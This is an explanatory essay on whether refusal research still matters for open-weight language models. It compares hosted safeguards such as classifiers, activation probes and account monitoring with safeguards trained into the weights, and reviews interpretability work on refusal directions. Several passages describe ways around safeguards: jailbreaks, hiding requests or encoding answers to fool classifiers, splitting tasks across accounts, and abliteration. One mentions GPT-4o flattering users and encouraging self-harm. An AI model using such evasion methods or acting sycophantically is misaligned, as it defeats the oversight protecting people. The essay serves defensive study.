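# Refusal research on open-weight models: safeguards that must live in the weights

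## The argument and the terms it uses

Refusal research studies how language models decline harmful requests. It covers how developers train this behaviour, what it looks like inside a model, how people get around it, and whether better training can make it harder to remove. Companies that run models on their own servers now also protect them in other ways, such as with filters and account bans. These protections don't apply to copies of open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change on their own computer. Some people conclude from the companies' added protections that refusal research is no longer needed, but whether it still matters for open-weight models is a separate question.

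### One request, two settings

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, a language model that anyone may download. Suppose somebody asks it for help making a biological weapon.

If a company hosts the model and the user reaches it over the internet, a separate program may screen the request before the model receives it. If the request passes, the model will probably decline, because OpenAI trained it to. If it answers anyway, another screen may block the answer before it reaches the user. The company can also link the attempt to an account and act later. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer who hosts a model can do: monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, and withdraw the model altogether. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix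 It*, the US government shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after launch because of an alleged way around its safeguards on hacking.

A user can instead download the model, which takes up about 13 gigabytes and runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. Nobody then screens the requests or the answers, and there is no account to close and no log that anyone else can read. Almost the only safeguards left are the model's trained tendency to refuse and any gaps in its knowledge, since OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training text. The user can spend as long as they like trying to get around these, by rewording the request or altering the model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that determined attackers could train the refusals away, and that the company could neither add protections afterwards nor revoke access.

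### Weights, activations and training

A language model consists of a very large set of learned numbers, called weights, and a fairly short procedure for combining them with an input to produce an output. The smaller gpt-oss model has about 21 billion weights. To train a model, the developer repeatedly runs it on examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and change. Users can reach an API-served model only through its provider's servers (an API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which other software sends requests to the model).

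The distinction between the two is a little blurred because some providers let customers train a hosted model further through the API. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that such services can override safeguards even though the provider never releases the weights.

Activations are the intermediate numbers a model computes while turning an input into an output. They differ with each request, while the weights stay the same. Anyone who has the weights can read and alter both. Much of the research on refusal studies activations, particularly a "refusal direction" along which the activations for refused requests differ on average from those for answered ones. However, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. Editing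 the weights so that a refusal direction no longer has its effect is commonly called abliteration, which CTC Sentinel (2026) explains as a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration".

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on additional data. In refusal training, which is one use of fine-tuning, the developer trains the model on harmful requests paired with refusals, or rewards it for refusing, which changes the weights until refusal becomes the likely output. This behaviour is stored in the same weights as everything else the model can do, so anyone who downloads the model gets it too, and further training can weaken it. Harmful fine-tuning is training that weakens a model's safeguards, whether or not anyone meant it to. It is one kind of tampering, which covers any change to weights or activations that can weaken safeguards. Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard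 survives tampering that leaves the model useful.

### Safeguards and threat models

A classifier here is a separate model that checks the text going into or out of the main model and flags what looks harmful. Anthropic has reported that its first-generation classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards) from 86% to 4.4%. Classifiers, usage monitoring and account enforcement are external safeguards. Weight-level safeguards are protections in the weights themselves. Refusal training produces one kind, and data filtering produces another by keeping selected material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Position* (2026), a paper on limiting what models can do, sorts protections by whether they act on the training data, the learning or the surrounding system. Only protections of the surrounding system are left behind when someone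 downloads a model.

Claims that a safeguard "works" mean little without a threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is, what they can access and what the defender controls. An attacker who can only send text to a server is much weaker than one who holds the weights, and a result against the first may be no evidence about the second. Tse and colleagues distinguish four types of attacker who hold the weights. Ordinary users change nothing and rely on tricks that others have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune or edit a model on a single machine, professional teams can do so at full scale, and well-resourced actors have money, data and computers comparable to those of the model's developer. If a professional team strips a model's safeguards and publishes the result, ordinary users can use that model without needing any skill themselves.

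### What the dispute is about

The view that other methods have overtaken refusal research draws on several published claims, though none goes quite that far. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that his team at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, broke every model it tried. One model took about ten minutes to break, while another, released six months later, took over seven hours. He credited the improvement mainly to targeted investment by companies, such as classifiers around the model and extra training, and much less to models getting smarter.

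A second source of the view is impatience with the academic literature. In *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, a 2025 post in the Blogposts series of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Rando complained that researchers were competing for slightly higher attack success rates without learning anything new about why models fail. He attributed most practical progress to complex closed systems with many components. But he was criticizing repetitive jailbreak papers, and his description of worst-case robustness as unsolved gives no reason to stop studying it.

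OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary of work by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), contrasts two kinds of safety training. The older kind teaches a model to judge the request and then either comply fully or refuse. The newer kind, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, scores the model's answer. It penalises answers that break the safety policy, more heavily for worse breaches, and rewards safe answers for being helpful. When asked for detailed settings for an electrical firing circuit for fireworks, OpenAI's earlier o3 model supplied them, while GPT-5 declined to give the specifics and offered safer help. The newer method departs from all-or-nothing refusal, but its results still live in the weights and the model still declines some things. For the question of what survives a download, it is therefore a newer kind of refusal training. Open-weight developers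 can use newer methods too. OpenAI taught its gpt-oss models to refuse by using "deliberative alignment", which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

Opponents mostly accept that hosted models have improved, but reply that the improvement depends on a provider running the model. Davies agrees, and reported "much, much less progress" where attackers can manipulate the weights directly.

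A more radical objection would apply to both hosted and open-weight models. In AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that defences against misuse must sit mainly outside models, because a model lacks the context to tell good uses from bad. The text of a phishing email is ordinary, and the malicious content is on the linked page, which the model never receives. A model could therefore refuse all phishing only by refusing to write emails. They favour downstream defences such as email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses, which work the same whether the attacker used a hosted model or a downloaded one. They make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, and consider it important to train models to refuse to produce it. A reply, *AI safety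 is sometimes a model property* (2024), argued that some measures belong in the model and others in the system or its setting, and that blanket statements either way are unhelpful. On that view, each type of harm has to be considered separately.

### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the argument for continued work on refusal in open-weight models runs as follows.

1. External safeguards supply much of the protection of API-served models.
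2. External safeguards do not bind a person who holds the weights.
3. What still protects against misuse of that person's copy is chiefly what the weights carry.
4. Research can make weight-level safeguards meaningfully more durable.
5. Open-weight models are capable enough, and enough people use them, for this to matter.

Conclusion: research on refusal inside the weights stays relevant for open-weight models.

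Premise 1 is easy to overstate. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes leading closed developers as relying on a combination of training, content classifiers and enforcement of usage policies, without specifying how much each contributes. The argument requires only that at least one important safeguard is missing when someone downloads the model.

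Almost nobody disputes premise 2, that external safeguards do not bind someone who has the weights. Casper and colleagues think filters are well worth releasing with an open model, but also that users can trivially switch them off. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) likewise describes such guard models as useful in deployment but unable to prevent changes to the weights. Classifiers can also be downloaded. OpenAI publishes a family called gpt-oss-safeguard, which a school running an open model may find useful. But whoever runs the model decides whether to use a classifier, so it works only when that person wants the protection.

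The claim that the safeguards that remain after release are chiefly in the weights (premise 3) is broader than the conclusion, because it covers everything the weights carry, and refusal is only one part of that. Tse and colleagues write that after release safety training is "the only mitigation that continues to apply", but this is too strong by their own account, since elsewhere they rank data filtering among the most durable defences available. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, group filtering with safety training as safeguards "baked into the model parameters". Some safeguards also remain outside the weights. Hosting platforms can take copies down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual misusers but not for motivated ones, and the downstream defences that Narayanan and Kapoor favour remain in place.

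Premise 4, that research can make these safeguards meaningfully more durable, is the most disputed. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make removal onerous. Tse and colleagues call tamper resistance one of the central open technical challenges, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which urges developers to invest in such safeguards, describes them as early-stage and technically demanding. None of these sources promises permanent protection, and the disagreement is over how much delay or expense would count as meaningful, and for whom. Even if a safeguard defeats a skilled developer with one machine, a professional team may remove it and post the resulting model. If that is what usually happens, what matters is how much time and money removal takes for the most capable person willing to share the result.

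Premise 5 is empirical and has two parts. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, which supports the part about capability. Whether a release matters also depends on its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what people could already do without it. Durable refusal in a new model prevents little harm if an older model with no working safeguards can be used for the same task.

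### How strong a conclusion

People who accept all five premises can still disagree about the conclusion because "relevant" is vague. It may mean that refusal research on open-weight models is still useful, that it is central to making those models safe, or that it should take priority.

The research is useful if even a modest version of premise 4 holds, in which better methods make removal harder for some attackers. Even without that premise, it could help people who never meant to remove safeguards. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can erode a model's safeguards by accident, and a business that adapts an open model for customer service would presumably want its refusals to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this much, given the exceptions they make.

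Calling the research central implies that refusal in particular, and not just the weights in general, provides a large share of the remaining protection. It also requires refusal to hold up against people trying to remove it. Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems for the safety of open-weight models, spread over training data, training methods, evaluation, release and monitoring. They include tamper-resistant training but exclude general safety fine-tuning, such as ordinary refusal training, because it has no distinct implications for open weights. If they are right, a paper that makes refusal survive tampering might be central to open-weight safety, but a paper that only improves refusal on an untouched model is not, however good it is.

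The claim that refusal research should come first is about priorities. The same researchers and money could go to data filtering, testing how models behave after tampering, staged releases or downstream defences. None of the five premises compares refusal research with these alternatives, so a person could accept all five and still fund data filtering first.

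## Which safeguards stay behind when a model is downloaded

In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to all customers and Claude Mythos 5.2 to organizations it had vetted. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, and Fable's stronger safeguards on biology and cybersecurity allow its general release. For the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the weights are identical. Anyone who obtained a copy of those weights would have a model with less protection than either product.

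### What surrounds a hosted model

Fable's classifiers block high-risk hacking tasks and most biology research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic usually passes a blocked request to a less capable model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology, which responds instead. Other software looks for patterns of misuse across many requests, and Anthropic keeps most customers' data for 30 days for this purpose.

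Anthropic can also retune these safeguards whenever it likes, and customers don't have to install anything to get the changes. It set the classifiers cautiously when it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, and they triggered in under 5% of sessions, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Some of the blocked questions were harmless. *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, recounts that one of its journalists asked "What is protein?" and got the weaker model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had cut biology blocks by about 85% by August. In early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, and Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards are just as robust.

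OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published before the release of GPT-6 Astra, describes a similar arrangement of trained refusals, classifiers around the model (including some that read its activations), and later analysis of usage to find and disrupt abuse. Accounts that OpenAI considers risky are refused a wider range of hacking requests. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI planned to reduce cybersecurity refusals only for a small, separately approved group, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

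The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, also describes less automated measures. Staff may review flagged conversations, and a company may end a user's session or, in severe cases, contact the police. The Forum acknowledges that people can sometimes get past a classifier by splitting a task into harmless-looking steps or across several accounts, which is one reason companies monitor more than a single exchange.

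### How the classifiers work

Anthropic has published the most detail about its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first generation, which has since been replaced, though people still cite its results. The company wrote a "constitution" listing allowed and disallowed kinds of content, such as recipes for mustard (allowed) and mustard gas (disallowed). It used Claude to generate many example prompts and answers of each kind, including translations and imitations of known jailbreaks. It then trained two classifiers on the examples, one for prompts and one for answers.

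In a test of 10,000 machine-generated prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the classifiers cut successful jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They raised computing costs by 23.7%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

A public demonstration in February 2025 was a harder test, because people could keep adjusting their attacks. The system held for five days. By the end of the seventh, four participants had obtained detailed answers to all eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. The conditions favoured the attackers, since an automatic grader gave them quick feedback and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal service, the company could have investigated users who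 kept setting off the classifiers and fixed the weakness.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) described two weaknesses of that design. Attackers could scatter the pieces of a harmful request through innocent text, or get the model to answer in a code that looked harmless to a classifier that read only the answer. These tricks also made the model less capable. One cut Claude Opus 4's score on a set of hard science questions from 74% to 32%, and another cut it to 49%. The gap between the two lower scores worried the team because it suggested that attackers could find tricks that reduced performance even less. They replaced the prompt classifier with one that reads the answer together with the question.

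This worked better but cost more, so the team added a cheap first stage. The final system starts with a probe, which is a simple formula applied to the main model's activations. At each token (a word or part of a word) the probe computes

p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations at that point, w is a list of coefficients learned from examples, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the result into a number between 0 and 1. The result is an estimate of the probability that the exchange is harmful. During training the team averaged the raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one alarming word would not be enough to trigger the probe. The main model has to compute its activations anyway, which makes the probe almost free.

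If the probe's score passes a threshold, a separate language model trained as a classifier checks the exchange. The system then combines the two raw scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier, and blocks the exchange if the combined score is high enough. Using both improves accuracy because they tend to make different mistakes. In a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier.

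The team paid people to attack each version. A "high-risk" break in the table is an attack that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the old design | High-risk breaks | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers (old design) | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading both sides | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
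| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The computing required fell sharply, and Anthropic estimates that the final system needs about 1% of the computing used to serve Claude Opus 4. The gain in robustness is harder to measure because there were so few breaks. There was one break in 198,000 attempts, compared with about four expected at the old design's rate, which is encouraging but could partly be luck. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. Experts outside the paid programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version with a small and a larger classifier, although they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

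Anthropic's summary gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper's figure includes all the traffic the system flagged. Some of that traffic may have been harmful, so the false alarm rate is at most 0.05%. The often-quoted improvement from 0.38% compares the new system with the one from 2025, but the team's rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073% of traffic.

### How much protection comes from outside the weights

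The 86% figure comes from a test that Anthropic built out of jailbreaks, including many of the most effective ones. The test left out plain requests for something harmful, which refusal training handles best, so the figure doesn't prove that refusal training does almost nothing. The test does show that classifiers add a great deal against people who are trying to get around the training, which is enough for premise 1.

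That test also covered only weapons, and Cunningham and colleagues tested their classifiers only on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. At launch, Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by training another on its outputs. These results provide little evidence about how much external safeguards contribute in areas such as harassment or fraud, where a company may depend more on the model's own refusals.

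Companies with good classifiers still work on refusals too. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's own tests of hacking jailbreaks, which cover only one kind of misuse, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It says that it invested further in the model itself for this release. But according to the GPT-6.2 system card, as quoted by thezvi, OpenAI adjusted the models' refusal boundaries after their resistance to jailbreaks got worse.

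In Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but refused malicious coding and computer-use tasks about as often. On Anthropic's website, safety instructions in the system prompt (text that the company puts before every conversation) improved the model's behaviour.

Premise 1 is well supported for the most dangerous subjects, but the evidence doesn't show that external safeguards have replaced refusal training. It also may not show how good refusal training could be. Anthropic wants to sell help with biology and security to vetted organizations and uses the same weights for everyone else, so it has a reason to leave more of this help in the weights and block it with external safeguards. A developer planning to publish its weights can't rely on external safeguards.

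### What works when the user controls the computer

Each of these safeguards works only if somebody runs it. The test of premise 2 is whether a safeguard still works when the user owns the computer and doesn't want the safeguard.

| Safeguard | Does it still work? |
|---|---|
| Classifiers on prompts and answers | No. The user can leave them out. |
| Probes on activations | No. They read the model's activations, but they are separate from its weights. |
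| Passing requests to a weaker model | No. Nobody else directs the traffic. |
| Safety instructions in a system prompt | No. The user writes the system prompt. |
| Monitoring, account limits and vetting | No. There is no account. |
| Patches and withdrawal | No. The user can keep the old copy. |
| Refusal training, including newer kinds | Yes, until somebody weakens it. |
| Data filtering | Yes, although the user can supply some of the missing information. |

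OpenAI refuses a wider range of requests from risky accounts, and this may depend partly on behaviour that it trained into the model. But a downloaded copy has no information about the account, so nothing would trigger the wider refusals.

Anthropic is also testing a feature for businesses in which automated monitoring runs on prompts and responses stored on the customer's own systems. This external safeguard works because Anthropic still runs the model and can stop serving a customer who switches the monitoring off.

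Premise 2 could one day have exceptions. Tse and colleagues discuss early ideas for encrypting a model's weights or locking them to particular hardware, so that the model would run only after an authorized decryption step. This would restrict even people who had downloaded the file. But nobody has demonstrated it on a model near the frontier, and a model that needs permission to run would arguably no longer be open-weight in the ordinary sense.

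### Reasoning about safety travels with the weights

People who call refusal training outdated often cite better classifiers together with models that reason about safety rules before they answer. When a model is downloaded, the classifiers stay behind on the server, but the reasoning comes with the model because it is learned in training.

OpenAI's version, deliberative alignment, has two stages. In the first, OpenAI gives a model a request and the relevant parts of a written safety policy, and the model writes its reasoning and an answer. Another model, which also has the policy, grades the results. OpenAI keeps the good ones, deletes the policy from the prompt, and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without it. In the second stage, the model answers more requests, and a grader that can see the policy rewards answers that follow it. After training, the model can apply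 the policy without having it in the prompt.

Researchers hope that a model that works through the reasons for a rule will handle unfamiliar requests better than one that has only learned which requests to refuse. For example, it might refuse a request for a weapon written in a strange format, but answer a harmless question that contains an alarming word.

OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models this way and then released their weights. In OpenAI's own tests, both sizes resisted a standard set of known jailbreaks about as well as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of the time. This is good evidence that the behaviour survives a download. The models did worse than o4-mini when a user's message conflicted with the system prompt, so strict system prompt instructions are likely to restrain gpt-oss less reliably than o4-mini.

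Those tests used unaltered models, and attackers could only send them text. They don't show that reasoning makes refusals harder to remove, and OpenAI never promised that it would. The Frontier Model Forum lists deliberative alignment among current methods of training behaviour, and warns that such methods leave a model's underlying abilities in place and that further training can quickly undo their effects. It gives no separate results for deliberative alignment, so experiments on altered models are needed to find out whether reasoning helps at all against tampering.

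Companies that host a model can also monitor its reasoning, a safeguard that doesn't come with a downloaded model. OpenAI runs classifiers that check Astra's reasoning and actions for unauthorized behaviour and can stop a task partway through. A downloaded model's reasoning may be just as readable, but there may be no one other than the user to read it.

### Guard models released beside open weights

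Some developers give away classifiers as well as models. The Frontier Model Forum mentions Meta's Llama Guard 4, which has 12 billion weights, and Google's ShieldGemma family, which ranges from 2 billion to 27 billion. Unlike most classifiers, OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads a policy written by its user and applies it to a piece of text, so a forum for teenagers and a medical charity can use the same model with different rules.

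An output filter that is itself a model is still an external safeguard, because its weights are separate from the main model's. Casper and colleagues leave output filters off their list of open-weight safety problems partly because users can easily disable them.

Tse and colleagues think guard models can still prevent accidental misuse, deter unsophisticated attackers and give other developers something to build on. Turning guards on by default would help, because many people never change default settings. But the extra memory a guard needs makes this harder. A guard with 12 billion weights is more than half the size of gpt-oss-20b, and someone whose laptop can barely run the main model may not have room for it.

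A probe would take up far less room, and a developer could publish one with the weights. But probes generally need retraining for each new version of a model, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A business that fine-tuned its copy might have to retrain the probe, or at least check that it still worked.

### Open models run by a hosting company

Many people who use open-weight models never download them. The largest models need expensive hardware and some expertise to run, and Tse and colleagues think this concentrates the risk of misuse of frontier models among well-resourced actors. Everyone else can pay a hosting company to run the model, then send it requests over the internet, much as they would with Claude or ChatGPT.

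External safeguards can work well for those customers. The host can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts, and a classifier works the same way whether or not the model's weights are public. Tse and colleagues regard hosting and distribution platforms as some of the main places where anyone can still control access after a release.

Anthropic also offers Fable 5.2 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company can start serving it without Anthropic's agreement. Any company with the hardware can host a downloadable model, subject to the licence and the law, and can choose weak filters or none. A customer who dislikes one host's rules can move to another or, with enough money, rent computers and run the model privately.

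A determined attacker therefore faces only the filters of the most permissive host they can find. Careful hosts can still stop people who won't look elsewhere, and may also stop people who lack the skill to run a large model themselves, provided that no permissive host is easy to find. For the largest open models, host filtering could be a substantial part of the protection, but there don't seem to be good figures on how many hosts filter, or how well.

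Premise 3 is that the safeguards left after a download are chiefly those in the weights. This is true of a person who wants to misuse a private copy, apart from external defences such as email scanners. It is less true of a business that chooses to run a guard model, and it isn't true of someone using a well-filtered host. The argument for refusal research depends on the premise only for the private copy, but an estimate of the total risk of a release should include the other users too.

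### A release cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model most ChatGPT users were using at the time. Outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which had over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI cannot withdraw downloaded copies in the same way.

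Withdrawing a hosted model takes it away from everyone who was using it properly, but the option gives a company some room for error. Before Fable 5 came out, more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026). Days after the release, the US government shut down access over an alleged flaw. The flaw may not have been universal, but it suggests that even extensive testing can miss something serious.

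Tse and colleagues point out that when an open-weight developer publishes a fix, it helps only where people choose to install it. Many people would gladly install a fix for a flaw like GPT-4o's flattery. But when a fix makes a model better at refusing, the people it is meant to stop have a reason to keep the old copy.

Developers can at least delay publishing a model's weights, which they cannot undo. Z.AI, the Chinese company that co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model. It then widened access and offered the model through an API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Z.AI could still change the model in response to problems found in the early stages. After publication, any refusals it had trained into the weights would have to withstand attacks nobody had thought of yet, without further help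 from the company.

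## What refusal looks like inside a model

Knowing what happens inside a model when it receives a harmful request helps in judging whether research could make refusals harder to remove. No single weight holds a rule about what to refuse. Part of the process turned out to be surprisingly simple, though researchers disagree about how simple.

### The difference between two averages

A language model passes each token of its input through a stack of layers. It keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each token, and each layer adds to the values in that list. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has 16 layers and uses 2,048 numbers per token.

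Mathematicians call such a list of numbers a vector and treat it as a position in space. Two numbers give a position on a map, and three give a position in a room. The same arithmetic works with 2,048 numbers, although nobody can picture a space with that many dimensions.

To find a refusal direction, researchers run a model on a set of harmful requests and record the activations at one layer just before the answer begins, when they can reflect the whole request. They average the lists, number by number. Then they do the same for harmless requests and subtract:

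r = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless)

Suppose activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 1) for harmful requests and (2, 1) for harmless ones. The difference would be (3, 0), so the averages differ only in the first number. In a real model the difference has thousands of numbers, but it is still a single arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one.

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues proposed that this arrow controls refusal. They studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion weights. For each model, they computed the difference at many places in the network, then kept the version that controlled refusal best while changing little else.

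### Testing whether the direction causes refusal

The direction between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests proves little by itself, because the two sets of requests may differ in ways that have nothing to do with harm. Llorente-Saguer (2026) points out in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* that the harmful requests in one popular test set all end with a full stop, while the harmless requests that researchers often compare them with mostly don't. A program that checked only the punctuation could separate the two almost perfectly. Even a direction that does track harm might have no influence on the model's answer.

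Arditi and colleagues therefore changed the activations directly. They first removed whatever part of the activations lay along the direction while the models responded to 100 harmful requests. The unaltered models had refused nearly all of these, but after the change refusals dropped and the models gave unsafe answers. The team then added the direction while the models responded to 100 harmless requests, and the models began refusing those. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the physical benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

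Both changes affected refusal, which they should not have done if the direction were only a by-product of something else. Adding the direction shows only that it can trigger refusals, so the team also had to suppress it to test whether the model normally relies on it. Because suppression might stop refusals simply by breaking the model, they used a separate classifier to judge whether the answers contained harmful material, as well as counting phrases such as "I'm sorry". They concluded that the direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal. This fairly describes the models and requests they tested, but it doesn't rule out other directions that could have the same effect.

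All 13 models date from 2024 or earlier, but *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer releases and found that the newer ones did not always keep more refusal after abliteration.

### Recognising harm, declining, and being able to help

Three questions about a model and a harmful request are separate: whether the model's activations distinguish the request from a harmless one, whether the model declines it, and whether the model has the knowledge to do what the user asked. People often talk as if a model that refuses has also recognised the danger and could have helped.

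*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished a model's representation of harmfulness from its representation of refusal. In a chat model, a few fixed tokens follow the user's message and mark where the answer should start. The team compared activations at the end of the message with those at the end of the fixed tokens, in three chat models of 7 or 8 billion weights. They focused mainly on cases where a model refused a harmless request or answered a harmful one, because harmfulness and refusal otherwise occur together.

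At the end of the message, a model's activations for harmful requests that it answered resembled those for other harmful requests. A few tokens later, they resembled those for harmless requests, which the model also answers. Activations for harmless requests that the model wrongly refused first resembled those for other harmless requests, then those for harmful ones. So a model may refuse a question even when its activations represent the question as harmless, perhaps because of an alarming word.

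These patterns are correlations, so the team devised a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request the correct answer is "No", which is also a word typical of refusals. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The harmfulness direction seems to change how the model classifies the request, while the refusal direction mostly makes it more likely to say no.

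Tampering also affects refusal and the internal measure of harmfulness differently. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, refusals weakened but the harmfulness measure hardly changed. Llorente-Saguer found something similar in 12 small models from four families, each in a base version (before chat training), a chat version and a version with refusal removed. The best direction ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one about 98% of the time, and removing refusal changed that figure by at most 0.3 percentage points.

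A model with its refusals removed can therefore still represent a request as harmful. Someone could build a monitor on that signal, but it would make mistakes. Llorente-Saguer's direction detected about 80% of harmful requests at a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless ones.

In the same work, two ways of reading activations from the same layer gave directions about 73 degrees apart, and both separated harmful from harmless requests well. This is a reason not to treat any one direction as the place where a model stores harmfulness, since the direction researchers find depends partly on where and how they read the activations.

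A model's ability to answer a question is also separate from its willingness to answer. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Suppressing the refusal direction left the probability of the correct letter essentially unchanged. When the questions were open-ended, it reduced signs of refusal on those the model usually declined.

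### Is refusal one-dimensional?

Subtracting one average from another produces only one direction, so this method could not have revealed a second. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by starting with a random one and adjusting it in small steps. They wanted a direction that would make refusals more likely when added and, when suppressed, would make the model answer harmful requests without affecting its answers to harmless ones.

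The new directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference between averages, or better, and had milder side effects. Suppressing the ordinary refusal direction lowers scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. The new directions reduced that loss by about 40% on average.

The team then looked for whole regions of directions that work. They described each region as a cone, made up of every mixture

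λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ zero or more (but not all zero)

where the b's are directions at right angles to each other. With two of them, the cone is the wedge between two arrows. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, although more of the directions inside worked poorly as the number of dimensions rose. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported larger cones.

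Directions at right angles may still depend on each other. Later layers use the output of earlier ones, so suppressing one direction early on can weaken another later, as the team observed. They therefore set a stricter standard, requiring that suppressing either direction leave the other's strength unchanged at every layer. Several directions met this standard, though those found later in the search tended to have weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, suppressing more of them together removed more refusals, which suggests that their effects are at least partly distinct.

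A search this flexible might find directions that never matter in normal use. To check, the team looked for text that would weaken one of the independent directions when added to a harmful request. The text they found got past the model's refusals 36% of the time, so ordinary input can at least affect that direction. They acknowledge that using the same example answers in every search may have limited how distinct the directions could be.

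Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including refusals of requests that are dangerous, that are too vague, or that require a body the model doesn't have. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two arrows pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to 0. The directions for refusals based on safety or content policy were more similar to each other than to the directions for refusals about missing information or abilities.

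Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect, raising refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. At the strongest setting, Gemma 2 9B refused at least 92% of both, whichever direction the team used. Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because the directions' effects can't differ much once a model refuses almost everything. But the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones was much the same at weaker settings, although the directions unrelated to safety raised refusals a little more gradually.

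The wording did change. One direction produced reminders that the model isn't human, another confusion, and others warnings about the law. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly reports that a direction specific to missing knowledge shifts the stated reason for refusing towards not knowing, while one specific to safety shifts it towards harm.

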